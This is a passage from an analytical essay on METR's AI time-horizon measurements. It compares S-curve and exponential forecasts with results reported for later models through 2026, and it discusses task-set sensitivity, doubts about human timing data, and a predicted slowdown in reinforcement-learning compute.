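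Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the same 15 horizons. The size of the errors implies that the horizons were measured in minutes, so the square root of each mean squared error gives a curve's typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
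| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve was bound to do well here because it was the only model fitted to minimise this error. METR's line minimises errors in logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the results of individual tasks. The two-part exponential model in the last row becomes METR's simple exponential when g is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is more than eight times as large, a difference that reflects the fitting procedures more than AI progress.

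Ge and colleagues acknowledged that some of the curves were not directly comparable and that their own model had more parameters. They scored every curve on the data used to fit it because the sample was small. A rolling-origin test would have been more informative, even with so few AI models. The forecast can now be tested against newer AI models.

### What later models scored

METR posted a result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the date on the preprint. Cotra puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours. For November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The table compares these results with the S-curve's implied ceiling.

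| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 | 1.4 to 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 | – | 12 |

The intervals for Opus 4.5 include the fit's ceiling of about 3.3 hours, so that model alone did not refute the fit. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above the ceiling. Scott Alexander included this fit in his list of premature plateaus.

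The original exponential forecast was also too slow. The next table compares several forecasts for late 2026. The last forecast applies the growth rate that METR published in January 2026 to Opus 4.5's revised horizon.

| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | at most about 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 7 hours |
| Cotra's median, from January 2026 | 24 hours |
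| Doubling every 4.3 months from Claude Opus 4.5 | about 37 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

Cotra had given a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks during 2026, but the forecast was too low by far more than that change is likely to explain.

The two-part model puts the inflection of reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then falls below it. That exponential was already too low, so the two-part forecast was too low even before its predicted slowdown began.

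These results refute both fitted curves, but not the general hypothesis that AI capability is a product of technologies that each level off. Its defenders can say that another technology arrived in 2026, such as AI that helps with AI research. But if they can add a technology whenever growth continues, no result can count against the hypothesis. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology and how much the existing ones can still contribute.

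Ge and colleagues' paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, under a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, but it mentions no later models. Comparing the February curves with the results of models released afterwards would be a good start.

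METR rejects logistic curves for different reasons. It calls them a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That claim needs rewording, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits about as well as an exponential. METR also says that small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, which is right, as the section on early data showed.

### Four curves through the same data

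The 2026 LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that the data do little to constrain the long-term forecast. It uses Bayesian statistics to re-estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so if it rises in a straight line over time, the time horizon grows exponentially.

Four shapes for ability over time predicted held-out results almost equally well: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. The table shows when each reaches two very long horizons. Some forecasters treat a horizon of 125 years of human work as the point where AI could fully automate coding.

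| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each date is an average with its own interval. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line's interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033. The post also includes a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

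Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis had left out models from before 2023, and he expected the full record to favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still scored about equally well. However, the older data introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

Kwa had more success with his other objection. The author had argued that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold because it calculated them for a task of typical difficulty. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success more than the easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the curve already reflects much of that variation. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's figures were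 about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

The author conceded that METR's method does not describe a typical task, but the two did not settle how long the 80% horizon is. A statistician who works with METR reported in the discussion 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figures also depend on the 50% ones, and the two trends are not independent evidence. A METR note from January 2026 explains that better performance on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon for this reason.

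### How much depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizons of the first two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Such changes make the trend steeper because they lower early points and raise late ones.

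| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6× |
| Original | since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| Original | since 2024 | 3.6 months | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17× |

METR believed the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that this explained much of the change. The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks.

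The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, again citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is longer than the 2.9 months in the last row, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because both the tasks and the models had changed. It is also weak evidence against a very recent slowdown, because a few months of slower growth would barely change a trend line fitted to several years of data.

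Task length is a useful measure only if longer tasks are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can rise more steeply in some places than in others, and it predicted held-out tasks better on all twelve of their measures.

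The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold. The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn that if task difficulty rises unusually steeply with length somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons will appear to level off there even while ability keeps rising. If difficulty is flat there, horizons will rise sharply. A forecaster who sees either pattern should check the difficulty of the tasks before announcing a change in AI progress.

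The human completion times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

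The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Only an error whose factor varies with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind, which the public data can't rule out. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional. The true horizons of recent models would then be longer, and growth even faster.

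### What the horizon leaves out

The shortage of long tasks weakens the results for the newest models most. METR found in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on those of older models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

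The small number of tasks is a weakness in METR's measurements, because one kind of problem can have a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, points out that METR had only six tasks of two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The model solved none of the six. The post speculates that Anthropic may have held back the model's cybersecurity skills for safety reasons, and suggests that a company could raise its score by training on such contests.

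The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the project could often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do an employee's full day of work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it.

AI models are still weak at judgement. In the November update, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. They were getting better at designing tests of AI, and METR's rating rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but the tests were not yet useful. OpenAI similarly reported that week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

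Ramez Naam's comparison, described in the previous section, put this gap at more than thirtyfold. If the gap is constant, horizons on real work follow the same exponential about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. If it is widening, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests. A comparison at one date can't show which is happening, so companies would have to publish the same figures repeatedly to show whether the gap is changing.

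### The predicted slowdown from reinforcement learning

Some forecasters have tried to predict the trend from its causes instead of its shape. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, drives much of the recent progress on tasks that a computer can check. Developers initially used a small share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute.

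Compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute for long. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share reaches 10% after one year and 50% after two. From then on its share can at most double, so its growth must soon slow to about that of the total.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post about the revised trend, predicted on these grounds that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. This argument is better than fitting an S-curve to past horizons because it identifies the limit and gives a rough date for the slowdown.

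In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that there had been fairly good reasons to expect reinforcement learning to produce a surge that year, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

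The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. The reported doubling time in November 2026 was still only 3.6 months, and progress at Anthropic had sped up (see the previous section). Cotra noted that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing said the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, but she thought it already had.

The prediction could still come true in 2027. The mechanism behind it may already be at work, if gains from reinforcement learning are slowing while AI assistance speeds up the rest of the research. Outsiders can't check when reinforcement learning will run out of room to expand, because the leading companies don't publish how much of their training compute goes to it.
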